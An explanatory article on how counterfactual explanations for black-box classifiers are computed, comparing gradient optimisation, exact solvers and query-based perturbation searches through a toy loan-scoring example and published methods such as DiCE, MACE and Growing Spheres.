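# Counterfactual explanation methods for black-box models: how search, optimisation and human editing differ

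## What is a counterfactual explanation, and what can be asked of a black box?

A counterfactual explanation explains one output of a predictive model by describing how the input would have had to differ for the model to return something else. The usual example is a refused loan, where the applicant earned £30,000 and the bank would have lent if they had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) used that example in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, which brought the idea to a wide audience in law and machine learning. In *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them*, Guidotti (2022) traces the first counterfactual method that solves an optimisation problem to earlier work by Cui and colleagues (2015), who did not use the word "counterfactual".

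Counterfactual explanations belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models intelligible to people. Many such models are black boxes, whose outputs can be observed but whose inner workings are hidden or too complex to read. Even the small neural network that Wachter and colleagues trained to predict law students' grades had 941 adjustable weights, and a list of them would explain little. Most explanation methods try to give a simplified picture of the inner workings, whereas a counterfactual describes how the output depends on facts outside the model, such as income. Producing one requires finding the right changed input. An algorithm can do this by minimising an objective or by trying out changes and recording the model's outputs, or a person (lately also a language model) can write the changed version directly.

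A toy lender will serve as the running example. It computes a score from an applicant's income and debt, both in thousands:

score = 0.1 × income − 0.5 × debt

and approves anyone who scores 3 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 2 scores 3 − 1 = 2, so the lender refuses. With an income of 40 and the same debt, the score would have been 3. Clearing the debt would also have done it, and so would an income of 35 with a debt of 1. All three alternatives lie on the line income = 30 + 5 × debt. That line is the model's decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the output switches from one class to the other.

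### The definition

Write x for the original input, f for the model, y' for the wanted output and d for the distance function, the rule that assigns a number to how far one input lies from another. The counterfactual x' is then the solution to this problem:

minimise d(x, x') over all inputs x', subject to f(x') = y'

*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) gives nearly this as the classic definition. Its version minimises a penalty on the change itself, so one formula covers both numbers and categories. A change to income is added to the old value, while a change of occupation replaces it. The choice of d is open, and the nearest counterfactual depends on it.

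The formula describes an ideal. As Artelt and colleagues point out, most existing methods return some x' that satisfies the condition but cannot guarantee that it is the nearest. So in practice, "counterfactual" means any changed input offered because the model gives it a different output, whether or not it is the nearest.

The language of nearness comes from philosophy. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis used possible worlds to analyse sentences of the form "if A had been the case, C would have been the case". Roughly, such a sentence is true if C holds in the worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Wachter and colleagues borrow the "closest possible world", but instead of asking what would follow from a supposition, they start from the outcome, an approved loan, and look for the closest world that contains it. They also admit that their procedure looks more like that of the computer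 scientist Judea Pearl, who studies causes by setting a variable to a new value in a kind of "mini-surgery".

Unlike Pearl, however, Wachter and colleagues don't use a model of what causes what. In the toy example, income rises to 40 while debt stays at 2, and it doesn't matter whether a person who earned more would also have borrowed more, because the statement is only about the lender's formula. Their own example is a woman who trusts a man because he is a Capricorn. "If he weren't a Capricorn, she wouldn't trust him" can be a true statement about her beliefs whether or not star signs affect anything. A separate branch of research uses causal models, but Artelt and colleagues note that these are often unknown in practice, and someone has to estimate them from data or get them from experts.

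### What it is for, and what makes a good one

Wachter and colleagues set three aims for explanations: to help the person affected by a decision understand why it was made, to give that person grounds for contesting it, and to show what would have to change for a better result under the current model.

One counterfactual can sometimes do all of this. The toy applicant learns from "With no debt, you would have got the loan" that her debt counted against her. If she paid it off last month and the lender's record is out of date, she has grounds to contest the refusal. If she still owes the money, she can aim to pay it off.

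The first aim is the weakest. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020) argue in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* that counterfactuals don't explicitly answer the "why" question and only suggest how to reach the desired outcome. That seems a little strong, since learning that a higher income would have sufficed tells an applicant something about why, though not much. An applicant told only about the income of 40 learns nothing about debt, which weighs five times as heavily per thousand. Wachter and colleagues concede the same limitation in a case that matters for contesting decisions. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the model's treatment of that person depends on race, but one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show whether race mattered.

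Advice about the future also depends on the model staying the same until the applicant returns, as Verma and colleagues point out. A lender who retrains the model in the meantime may refuse her again, even if her income has reached 40.

Since many changed inputs can produce the wanted output, researchers judge them by several criteria. Five recur throughout the literature:

- Validity is whether the model, when someone queries it on the counterfactual, gives the intended output.
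- Proximity is the closeness of the counterfactual to the original input under the chosen distance function.
- Sparsity is how few features the counterfactual changes.
- Plausibility is how far the counterfactual resembles cases that occur in the world, which researchers usually estimate from training data.
- Actionability is whether the person concerned could make the suggested change.

In the toy example, an income of 40 is valid and changes one feature, while an income of 35 with a debt of 1 is valid and changes two. An income of 39 is closer than 40 and just as sparse, but it is not valid because the score is 2.9. Smyth and Keane (2021), in *A Few Good Counterfactuals*, illustrate implausibility with the advice that a house would fetch a higher price if it had 2.32 bedrooms.

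When a model has more than two classes, researchers differ on what makes a counterfactual valid. Some accept any x' whose class differs from that of x, while others require one particular class. Smyth and Keane use the second, stricter test, as does the definition above, which specifies the output y' in advance.

These terms are not fully standardised. Guidotti writes "minimality" for sparsity and "similarity" for proximity, and notes that authors use "feasibility" for both plausibility and actionability. He also observes that a counterfactual can be useful without being actionable. "You would have got the loan if you were younger" doesn't help an applicant who wants to borrow, but it may be very useful to someone who suspects the lender of age discrimination.

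### How much of the model a method can see

We can distinguish four levels of access to a model that someone computing a counterfactual may have, from seeing only its yes-or-no outputs to having the complete model.

At the lowest level of access, each query returns only a label. *ACE* (Guerrero and Rojas, 2025) describes a bank that uses a third party's model for its loan decisions. The bank submits an application and gets back an approval or a rejection, and the model's owner may charge for every query. If the toy lender works the same way, raising the applicant's income from 30 to 31, 35 or 39 returns "refused" each time. Until the answer flips, the replies contain no sign that the change is helping.

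With access to the score, we can see whether a change helps. Raising income to 31 moves the score from 2 to 2.1, and raising debt to 3 moves it from 2 to 1.5. Three queries, including the one on the original input, therefore show that each extra thousand of income adds 0.1 and each extra thousand of debt subtracts 0.5. These rates hold everywhere because the toy model is linear. In a neural network they hold only near the starting point, so they have to be measured again after each step, which takes many queries when there are hundreds of features. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (2019) criticises Wachter's method for this, because the number of predictions it needs on a black box grows in proportion to the number of features.

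The next level up is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each feature, here (0.1, −0.5). Someone who has the network itself can compute the whole gradient in one pass, however many features there are. The model has to be differentiable, meaning its output varies smoothly with its input. A decision tree's output jumps from one value to another, so an optimiser has no slope to follow.

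Someone who knows the model's full structure doesn't need to probe it. In the toy example, they can write down the line income = 30 + 5 × debt and calculate the nearest point on it. Exact solvers need this level of access, and so do methods that go through the branches of a decision tree.

Verma and colleagues sort methods by a coarser scale, which groups access to labels and scores together as access to the prediction function. Of the 29 methods in their summary table, ten need only the prediction function, nine need gradients, eight need the complete model, and two can use either predictions or gradients.

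The phrase "black box" blurs these distinctions. The title of Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's paper fits the situation of the applicant, who can use the explanation without understanding anything about the model's interior. It fits the computation less well. They found their counterfactuals with Adam, an optimiser that runs on gradients, and to get gradients directly one needs the network. (One can approximate them from score queries, as Guidotti reports of a later method, which averages the change in output over random directions.)

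*GeCo* (Schleich, Geng and colleagues, 2021) defines a method as strictly black-box only if the model is available purely as an oracle that takes an input and returns an output. It reclassifies several systems advertised as black-box, including gradient methods, as "gray-box" on the grounds that they need the model's code. Even a strict black-box method may draw on other information. The search in *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse under Fixed LLM Budgets* (2026) has no access to the model's internals or the rows of its training data, but it uses feature constraints and distance scales derived from that data.

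*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) finds that research has tended to develop black-box methods for explainers and white-box methods for attackers. It notes that one might expect restricted access to be mainly an attacker's problem, since the organisation that has to explain a decision often owns the model. Black-box methods appeal partly because a method that needs only predictions works on any model. But Artelt and Hammer (2019), in *On the computation of counterfactual explanations*, warn that good counterfactuals for black boxes can be very hard to compute efficiently, even though access to inputs and outputs is enough in theory. They advise using the model's internals whenever they are available.

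### Sorting out the names

The names of the methods are used even less consistently than the names of the criteria. Wachter's method minimises a quantity that includes a distance, so Guidotti classifies it as optimisation, as does *PACE* (2026). Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, place it among techniques that use "random perturbation and search" because it alters the features of the original input, although only its starting points are random and it then follows the gradient. A year later, Keane and Smyth described it in a single paragraph as both an optimisation approach and "blind" perturbation.

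The confusion over the word "perturbation" continues. *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field into perturbation-based methods and instance-based ones, which build on real cases from the training data. Its example of a perturbation-based method is DiCE, a successor to Wachter's method that looks for several different counterfactuals at once, and it describes DiCE as an optimisation problem for gradient descent. In work on graphs, the word's meaning has shifted further. *Counterfactual Learning on Graphs* (2023) describes perturbation-based methods as learning a mask over the graph by solving an optimisation problem, and a search-based method as removing or adding edges until it meets the requirements.

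Genetic algorithms are hard to classify as either search or optimisation. A genetic algorithm mutates and recombines a population of candidate inputs, then selects the fittest for the next round. This involves perturbing inputs and querying the model, but the fitness rule usually contains a distance, as in GeCo, so the algorithm is also minimising something. Verma and colleagues count genetic algorithms as gradient-free optimisation, while Guidotti counts them as heuristic search. *CounterFlowNet* (2026) lists even the random-search variant of DiCE as optimisation-based.

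Guidotti sorts counterfactual explanation methods into four groups. Optimisation methods (30 in his table) define a loss and minimise it with an existing algorithm. Heuristic search methods (20) improve a candidate by making a series of local choices. Instance-based methods (4) pick the most similar real cases from a dataset, and decision-tree methods (5) fit a tree that imitates the black box and read the counterfactual off its branches. He grants that the last two groups could count as types of heuristic search. *A multi-criteria approach for selecting an explanation from the set of counterfactuals* (2024) adopts this scheme but describes it as only one of many.

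Comparing methods by how they get from x to x' is more useful. From here on, an optimisation-based method is one that defines an objective and solves it with gradients or an exact solver. A perturbation-based search generates changed inputs, queries the model on each and keeps those that work. Wachter's method with Adam is therefore optimisation-based, while GeCo is a perturbation-based search, even though its fitness rule includes a distance. An instance-based method that copies values from a real neighbour into the original input until the prediction flips is also a perturbation-based search.

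A human-guided edit is a change that a person writes, or steers by limiting what may change. It can overlap with search and optimisation, since an analyst who tells GeCo that age may only increase is steering the result. An edit that a person writes from scratch fits none of Guidotti's four categories.

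## How does an optimiser find the nearest counterfactual?

Optimisation-based methods reuse the machinery that trained the model. To train a neural network, engineers collect examples with known answers and look for the weights that keep the model's errors on them small. With w for the weights, xᵢ for the examples and yᵢ for their correct answers, training solves this problem:

minimise, over w, the sum of ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ) + ρ(w)

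The loss ℓ grows with the error on each example, and ρ is a penalty that discourages extreme weights. Wachter and colleagues turn the problem round. They hold the weights fixed and vary the input. The output the applicant wants, y', takes the place of the correct answer, and a penalty on distance from the original input takes the place of the penalty on weights. With a squared error as the loss, this gives:

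minimise, over x', λ(f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The number λ sets how much a miss costs relative to distance. The ideal definition of a counterfactual requires f(x') = y' exactly, and Wachter and colleagues recover it by also maximising over λ. If x' misses the target at all, a large enough λ makes the penalty as big as one likes, so only an x' that hits the target can win. A computer can't raise λ to infinity, so in practice the method is a loop:

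1. Start from a random x' and a modest λ.
2. Run Adam until the objective stops falling. At each step Adam computes the gradient of the objective and moves every feature downhill, adapting the step size to that feature's recent slopes.
3. If the output is still too far from the target, raise λ and run Adam again.
4. Repeat from other random starts and keep the best result.

The choice of Adam matters little. Wachter and colleagues report that any optimiser capable of training the model seems to work equally well.

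### The loan scorer, step by step

For the toy lender, take squared Euclidean distance (the squared change in income plus the squared change in debt) and a target score of 3. The objective becomes:

λ(0.1 × income − 0.5 × debt − 3)² + (income − 30)² + (debt − 2)²

For simplicity, this example uses plain gradient descent from the applicant's own figures, with λ set to 10. At the start, the score misses the target by 1 and the distance is zero, so the gradient is −2 for income and 10 for debt. Descent therefore raises income and cuts debt five times as fast. A step of 0.05 times the gradient gives an income of 30.1 and a debt of 1.5, which raises the score to 2.26. The next step raises it to 2.43. The steps get shorter because the miss is shrinking while the distance term pulls more strongly towards the starting point, and the score settles at 2.72, where the two balance.

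With a linear model we can work out the balance point by hand. The score falls short of 3 by 1/(1 + 0.26λ), where 0.26 is the sum of the squared weights, 0.1² + 0.5².

| λ | Income | Debt | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.08 | 1.60 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 30.28 | 0.61 | 2.72 |
| 100 | 30.37 | 0.15 | 2.96 |

The lender refuses all three. Even λ = 1,000 only gives a score of 2.996, and no finite λ gives 3. Squared error is almost flat near the target, so closing the last of the gap would reduce the penalty by less than it would add in distance from the original input. Overshooting doesn't help either, since a score of 3.2 would add both a penalty for the miss and extra distance. As λ rises, the solution approaches the decision boundary from the refusal side, towards an income of 30.38 and a debt of 0.08.

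The simplest remedy is to aim slightly past the boundary. With a target of 3.05 and λ = 100, the score is 3.01 and the applicant gets the loan. A target of 3.1 raises the score to 3.06 but gives a debt of minus £37, because nothing in the objective stops debt from going below zero. Someone has to add that limit and choose how far past the boundary to aim. The margin makes the counterfactual valid but requires a slightly larger change.

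(The income barely moves in any of these answers. Squared Euclidean distance treats a thousand of income and a thousand of debt as equally large changes, and debt has five times the effect.)

The toy objective is shaped like a bowl, so every starting point leads to the same minimum. A neural network's objective can have many dips, and gradient descent stops in whichever one it reaches, even if a much nearer counterfactual lies in another. The random starts are meant to reduce this risk, but they can't remove it. Wachter and colleagues note that the different dips can also provide a set of alternative explanations.

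### Several counterfactuals at once

Random starts are an unreliable source of alternatives, though, because several of them may end in the same dip. DiCE (short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) builds the variety into the objective. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, optimise k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together:

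minimise (1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y') + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first two terms are Wachter's, averaged over the set of counterfactuals, and the third rewards diversity. K is a square table of similarities whose entry in row i and column j is 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)). An entry is 1 when the two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows.

The determinant of K turns these pairwise similarities into one number. For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + D)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and about 0.94 at a distance of 3. The reward levels off below 1, so moving the two further apart soon adds too little to justify the extra distance from the original input. In a larger set, a single exact duplicate makes two rows of the table equal, which makes the determinant zero.

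Mothilal and colleagues also replace the squared error with a hinge loss. If the model outputs a probability and the target is 1, the squared error keeps pushing the probability towards 1 even after it passes 0.5 and the decision flips, so the applicant has to make needlessly large changes. The hinge loss is max(0, 1 − z × logit), where z is 1 or −1 depending on the wanted class and the logit is the model's raw score before conversion to a probability. For a wanted class of 1, the loss reaches zero once the logit is 1, a probability of about 0.73. This leaves a margin above 0.5, and the loss does not push the probability any higher.

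A grid search set λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, and the optimiser stops after at most 5,000 steps. A clean-up stage then restores the original values of numerical features that changed only slightly, as long as the prediction stays flipped.

On four datasets about loans, income and bail, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct, even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten at a time. On the bail data, most of the ten counterfactuals that random starts produced were duplicates or invalid. However, a more varied set has to include counterfactuals further from the original case. In the income data, one of DiCE's four counterfactuals for a single 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a service job was a married 65-year-old man with a master's degree. The user can prevent such changes by fixing features or limiting their ranges beforehand.

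DiCE doesn't achieve high validity on all datasets. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) ran it with default weights and found validity of at least 96% on three datasets, but on hospital triage records validity fell from 99% to 68% across five settings. DiCE is still a standard reference point. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) uses its definition in work on diverse sets.

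### Categories and decision trees

Gradient descent changes features in small steps, but some features can take only certain values. In Wachter and colleagues' model of law students' grades, race was coded as 0 or 1, but the optimiser returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4. The researchers therefore ran the optimiser once with each permitted value held fixed and kept the nearer result. This takes only two runs for a single feature with two values, but ten such features would need 1,024.

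DiCE needs only one run. It represents a category such as occupation with a separate number between 0 and 1 for each possible job, adds a heavy penalty unless the numbers sum to 1, and picks the job with the largest number at the end. This last step changes the input after the optimiser has finished, so the prediction may no longer flip, and checking this requires another query to the model.

Decision trees need a different approach because their outputs change in jumps, leaving the optimiser no slope to follow. *FOCUS* (Lucic, Haned and colleagues, 2019) replaces each split in a tree with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve centred on the threshold. If a tree approves incomes over 35, a gentle curve that rises from 0 to 1 gives an income of 34 a score of 0.27 and an income of 36 a score of 0.73, so a raise increases the score even before the income reaches 35. A steeper curve imitates the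 real split more closely but is flatter away from the threshold. The same substitution works for an ensemble, in which many trees vote.

The smoothed model only approximates the original, and in some of the FOCUS experiments the two agreed on as few as 70% of cases. FOCUS therefore takes the gradient from the smoothed model but uses the original model to check whether the prediction has flipped. Once it has, the prediction term drops out of the objective, and the remaining distance term draws the counterfactual back towards the original input.

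Lucic and colleagues' method, FOCUS, found a valid counterfactual for every case in all 42 settings they tried, but they tuned its parameters partly to achieve this and had removed all categorical features from the data. In 36 of the settings, they compared FOCUS with Feature Tweaking, which changes the input just enough to flip one tree in the ensemble. The counterfactuals from FOCUS were significantly closer to the original input on average in 20 of these settings and significantly further away in eight.

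### Handing the problem to an exact solver

Smoothing a model lets an optimiser use gradients. The alternative is to write the model as constraints for a general-purpose solver, which works without gradients by ruling out whole regions of possible answers until it can prove that one is the best.

For linear models this can be very fast. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, list the permitted changes to each feature and the cost of each change, and use an integer program (an optimisation problem whose variables are whole numbers) to pick one entry from every list. For the toy applicant, the lists might be:

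- Raise income by 0, 5 or 10, at a cost of 1 per thousand.
- Reduce debt by 0, 1 or 2, at a cost of 4 per thousand.

The chosen changes must add at least 1 to the score. Raising income by 10 has a distance of 10, raising it by 5 and repaying 1 has a distance of 9, and clearing the debt has a distance of 8, so clearing the debt gives the nearest counterfactual. A real problem has far too many combinations to check one at a time, but the solver can rule out most of them in large groups. In Ustun and colleagues' credit-scoring experiments, a commercial solver took less than a tenth of a second per person.

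Because the costs are stored in a list, they can follow any pattern, and categories need no special treatment. The solver can also prove that no solution exists. If the applicant can raise her income by at most 4 and repay at most 1, her best possible score is 2.9, and the solver reports that no permitted change will get her the loan. When gradient descent finds no solution, however, we don't know whether none exists or the search got stuck.

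Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2019) extend exact solving to trees, forests and small neural networks in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*. Their method, MACE, translates the model into a logical formula. Each path through a decision tree becomes a statement such as "income is over 35 and debt is under 1 and the output is approval". A ReLU neuron, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, becomes a choice between two cases. MACE adds the condition that the counterfactual lies within a distance δ of the original input. A solver then either finds an input that satisfies both the formula and this condition or proves that none exists.

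Repeating this with different values of δ narrows down the minimum distance. In the toy example, we measure distance by adding the change in income to the change in debt. An income of 40 is a counterfactual at distance 10, so the nearest one is at most 10 away. The solver finds a counterfactual within 5, then within 2.5, but none within 1.25 or 1.875, and then one within 2.1875. After these five calls, we know that the nearest counterfactual is between 1.875 and 2.1875 away. It is in fact at 2, where the applicant clears her debt. Each call halves the gap between the bounds. On MACE's scale, where distances run from 0 to 1, it takes 10 calls to narrow the gap to a thousandth and 17 to narrow it to a hundred-thousandth.

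Further conditions can be added to the formula. On census data, Karimi and colleagues found that when they measured distance by the largest change to any one feature, the nearest counterfactual for a random forest altered the person's age in 84% of cases. Forbidding changes to age increased the distance in those cases by about a third on average. *A Symbolic Approach for Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) uses a related translation into Partial Max-SAT, in which some logical conditions must hold and the solver satisfies as many of the others as it can.

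An exact solver guarantees that the counterfactual is valid and that no other is nearer (in MACE's case, by more than the chosen gap), given the distance function, the permitted changes and the model as the solver received it. The resulting advice may still not be sensible. For one borrower, a counterfactual from MACE changed the latest payment from $40 to $1,448 and the latest bill from $370 to $368. The guarantee also requires the complete model, even though the title of Karimi and colleagues' paper describes the method as "model-agnostic", which means only that it handles many kinds of model.

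### The price of a guarantee

The running time depends heavily on the model. At its finest precision, MACE took between 1 and 25 seconds on average for logistic regression (a linear model) and up to 108 seconds for a random forest. For a neural network with two layers of ten neurons, the average ranged from 100 seconds to more than 12 hours, depending on the data and the distance function. The neural network takes so long because each neuron has two cases, which gives about a million combinations for 20 neurons. Karimi and colleagues used an off-the-shelf solver on one processor and point out that specialised tools for verifying neural networks would be faster.

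Faster tools won't remove the underlying difficulty. According to a survey of complexity results by Artelt and colleagues, finding the nearest counterfactual takes polynomial time for a single decision tree or a single perceptron (a simple linear classifier), but is NP-hard for ReLU networks and tree ensembles. Polynomial time grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem. No known algorithm stays manageable on every instance of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

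Accepting a nearly optimal answer doesn't make the problem easier in the worst case. Artelt and colleagues prove that, if that belief is right, no efficient algorithm is guaranteed to come within even an exponentially large factor of the minimum of Wachter's objective. The proof covers ReLU networks with one hidden layer, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour models, all with yes-or-no features.

These results describe the hardest instances, which a bank may never encounter. We can also learn little from them about continuous features such as income, where theory is largely missing and nobody knows how far many gradient methods' answers are from optimal. Artelt and colleagues conclude that it might be reasonable to accept a counterfactual that is good enough to be useful, even if it isn't the nearest. That seems right for most applicants. Proof matters more when claiming that someone has no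 way to get the loan, because a heuristic can miss a counterfactual that exists.

More recent work applies mixed-integer linear programming, which combines whole-number and continuous variables, to somewhat larger networks. *CONFEX* (Bilkhoo, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) used it on networks with 50 hidden neurons, which allows a direct comparison with Wachter's method, based on gradient descent. On Californian housing data, the exact solver's counterfactuals were on average 0.02 away from the original input, compared with 0.08 for Wachter's method. On German credit data, only 84% of the counterfactuals from Wachter's method were valid.

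On the credit data, gradient descent's valid counterfactuals were apparently much closer than the exact solver's, with an average distance of 0.40 against 1.69. That can't be a fair comparison, because no counterfactual that meets the solver's conditions can be closer than the true minimum. Bilkhoo and colleagues attribute such cases to invalid counterfactuals, but they also say they excluded those from the averages. A more likely reason is that their solver had to return whole categories, while gradient descent could return fractional values.

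CONFEX's main contribution is to set the margin from data. An exact solver puts the counterfactual right at the decision boundary, where the model's prediction is least certain, and the 0.05 margin used for the toy applicant was arbitrary. CONFEX instead uses conformal prediction, which replaces a single predicted label with a set of labels. It uses held-out cases with known outcomes to decide how large the set must be to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. CONFEX accepts a counterfactual only if its set contains the wanted label and no other.

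The 90% figure holds for new cases that resemble the held-out ones, but a counterfactual produced by a solver may resemble none of them. CONFEX therefore divides the inputs into small boxes, uses the held-out cases in each box to set a separate threshold, and rejects any counterfactual too far from the middle of its box. On the housing data, this raised the average distance from 0.02 to 0.21 and the plausibility score, which runs from −1 to 1, from 0.38 to 0.72. With a single threshold for all inputs, the plausibility score was 0.36.

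Bilkhoo and colleagues checked the 90% target by using real test cases, whose true labels were known, as stand-ins for counterfactuals. With a single threshold, the sets contained the true label only about 71% of the time. Separate thresholds reached the target when the boxes were small but missed it when they were larger, so someone still has to choose the box size.

Bilkhoo and colleagues expect their approach to work poorly on very large models. Gradient methods handle such models better, but they can't guarantee a valid counterfactual.

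## How can a counterfactual be found by perturbing the input and querying the model?

An input can be changed in far more ways than anyone can test by querying the model, so perturbation-based searches differ mainly in how they choose which change to try next.

### Removing words until the class changes

One of the first methods of this kind came out of online advertising. Advertising companies use classifiers to keep firms' advertisements off pornographic pages, and someone has to explain why the classifier blocked a page. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, studied a classifier with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. They define an explanation as a set of words whose removal from the page changes its class, where removing only part of the set isn't enough. For one page the set was "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". "Welcome"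 makes sense given the entrance pages on which adult sites ask visitors to confirm their age.

Under this definition, a page has a finite number of candidate counterfactuals, one for each subset of its words. A complete search removes each word in turn, then each pair, then each set of three, until the class changes. It is certain to find the smallest set that changes the class, but the number of sets to test grows very quickly. In *Counterfactual Explanation Algorithms for Behavioral and Textual Data* (2019), Ramon, Martens and colleagues timed a complete search on a model that predicts people's gender from the films they have watched. The model classified one user, who had watched 34 films, as male, and at least six films had to be removed to change the prediction. Those 34 films form about 1.68 million sets of up to six, and the search took 116.92 minutes. For a user with 151 films, the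 search ran out of memory after the nearly 21 million sets of four.

Martens and Provost's algorithm, SEDC (Search for Explanations for Document Classification), avoids most of this work with a best-first search:

1. Remove each word by itself and query the model. Any word that changes the class is an explanation.
2. If none does, take the word whose removal moved the score furthest towards the other class, and try removing it together with each of the remaining words.
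3. Of all the sets tried so far, expand the one that moved the score furthest, skipping any set that contains an explanation already found. Repeat until the class changes or the search reaches its limit on rounds.

For the user with 34 films, the first round takes 34 queries, the second 33 and the sixth 29, for a total of at most 189. The shortcut doesn't make the explanation any larger in this case, because the model was a logistic regression, and Martens and Provost prove that SEDC's first explanation for a linear model is as small as any that exists. Each film contributes a fixed amount to the score, so no six films can lower it more than the six with the largest contributions.

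The shortcut can fail on a nonlinear model. If a classifier blocks any page that contains "casino" or "poker", and a page contains both, removing either word alone doesn't change the score, so the first round doesn't show which word to remove first. Ramon and colleagues ran into this problem with some nonlinear models. When no single removal changed the score, SEDC continued with a random feature and sometimes used up its 50 rounds. Across 13 datasets, it explained an average of 99% of the linear models' predictions but only 88% of the nonlinear models'. On a dataset of Facebook "likes", it explained only 70% of the nonlinear models' predictions.

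Ramon and colleagues' alternative, LIME-C, builds on LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on random perturbations of the input. LIME-C removes features in the order of their LIME weights until the class changes. It explained 92% of the nonlinear models' predictions and never took more than 9 seconds. SEDC took up to 212 seconds on difficult cases, though its median time was under a second on every dataset. SEDC also follows the same search path each time, whereas LIME-C starts from 5,000 random samples and can return a different explanation when rerun.

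The time each query takes matters as much as the number of queries. In the advertising study, SEDC took 3 seconds on average to find a first explanation for a linear model and 169 seconds for a nonlinear one. Martens and Provost attributed the difference to the nonlinear model, which took much longer to score a page.

### Sampling outwards from the original input

Removing words gives the search a short list of moves. Income and debt can change by any amount and in any combination, so there is no list to go through. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, deal with this by sampling at random, further and further from the original input. Their method, Growing Spheres, needs only labels from the model and no data besides the case it explains. It looks for an "enemy", meaning any input that the model puts in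 the other class:

1. Sample points at random inside a small ball around the original input and query the model on each. If any of them is an enemy, the ball may be too big to show where the nearest boundary lies, so halve the radius and sample again.
2. Once the ball contains no enemies, sample a thin shell just outside it, then the next shell, and so on until an enemy turns up. Keep the closest one.
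3. Take the feature that changed least and set it back to its original value. If the point is still an enemy, do the same with the next smallest change. Stop at the first reset that brings back the original class, and undo that reset.

The third step makes the answer sparse. Suppose the search finds the toy applicant an enemy with an income of 30.9 and a debt of 0.1, which scores 3.04. Income changed less than debt, so the algorithm tries setting it back to 30. The score falls to 2.95 and the lender refuses, so the algorithm keeps both changes. If the sampled debt had been −0.1, the reset would have worked. The applicant would then learn that she needs a debt of minus £100, because this method, like gradient descent, does not rule out negative debts.

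Laugel and colleagues accept such results because they want to explain the classifier, whether or not its behaviour makes sense. They tried the method on a random forest that predicts whether a news article will get more than 1,400 shares. For an article about the White House looking for programmers, two of the 58 features had to differ to change the prediction. The least popular article it referred to needed 2,016 more shares, and the most popular articles with the same keywords needed 913 more on average. No article in the test set needed more than 17 changes, and 80% needed nine or fewer.

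They also applied it to a model that tells handwritten eights from nines. The search changed at most 62 of the 784 pixels, many of them in the bottom left of the image, where an eight has a closed loop and a nine does not. But the results weren't proper digits, and a person would probably still have read one of the supposed eights as a smudged nine.

### Why random directions fail in high dimensions

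With two features, random sampling finds the boundary easily. The toy applicant's nearest crossing is at a Euclidean distance of 1/√0.26 = 1.96. A step 1.1 times as long in a random direction crosses the boundary only if it covers at least 1.96 along the direct route. The cosine of its angle to that route must then be at least 1/1.1 = 0.909, so the angle can be at most 24.6°. An angle of up to 24.6° on either side of the route covers 49.2° out of 360°, or about 14% of directions.

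Suppose the lender also records 48 features that have no effect on the score. The nearest crossing is still 1.96 away and the limit is still 24.6°, but the directions that satisfy it now form a small cap on a sphere in fifty dimensions. In d dimensions, the share of directions within an angle θ of a given one is:

share = ∫₀^θ sin^(d−2) φ dφ ÷ ∫₀^π sin^(d−2) φ dφ

For d = 2 the power is zero, so both integrands equal 1 and the share is 24.6/180, the same 14%. In high dimensions, nearly every random direction is almost perpendicular to the shortest path to the boundary. For d = 50 the integrand is the 48th power of the sine, which is negligible except near a right angle. The upper integral is about 5 × 10⁻²¹ and the lower one is 0.36, so only about one direction in 10²⁰ crosses the boundary.

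Growing Spheres doesn't get stuck, because its shells keep expanding. At twice the minimum distance, about one direction in 11,000 crosses the decision boundary, so a shell with the 10,000 samples used by Laugel and colleagues has a better than even chance of containing an enemy. That enemy is much further away than necessary and differs from the original input in all fifty features. The third step then has to remove the 48 useless changes, and it may stop too early. If a small change in income is essential, every larger useless change remains in the explanation.

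Sampling also requires many queries. Laugel and colleagues made each shell 0.001 thick, so at 10,000 samples per shell, reaching a distance of 0.1 takes about a million queries.

### Genetic search

A guided search uses the results of earlier queries to decide what to try next, and it can begin with changes to a single feature instead of all of them at once. GeCo does both. Schleich and colleagues built it on the assumption that a good counterfactual changes only a few features, so its population starts with the original input alone:

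1. For each feature, create 20 candidates that change only that feature. The new values come from a database of real cases, with common values more likely.
2. Query the model on every candidate and keep the fittest 100.
3. Mutate the survivors by changing one more feature in each, with five new values for every feature not yet changed.
4. Cross over the best candidates. If one changes only income and another only debt, their offspring changes both.
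5. Return to step 2, and stop when the best five candidates are all valid and a round has added nothing new to them.

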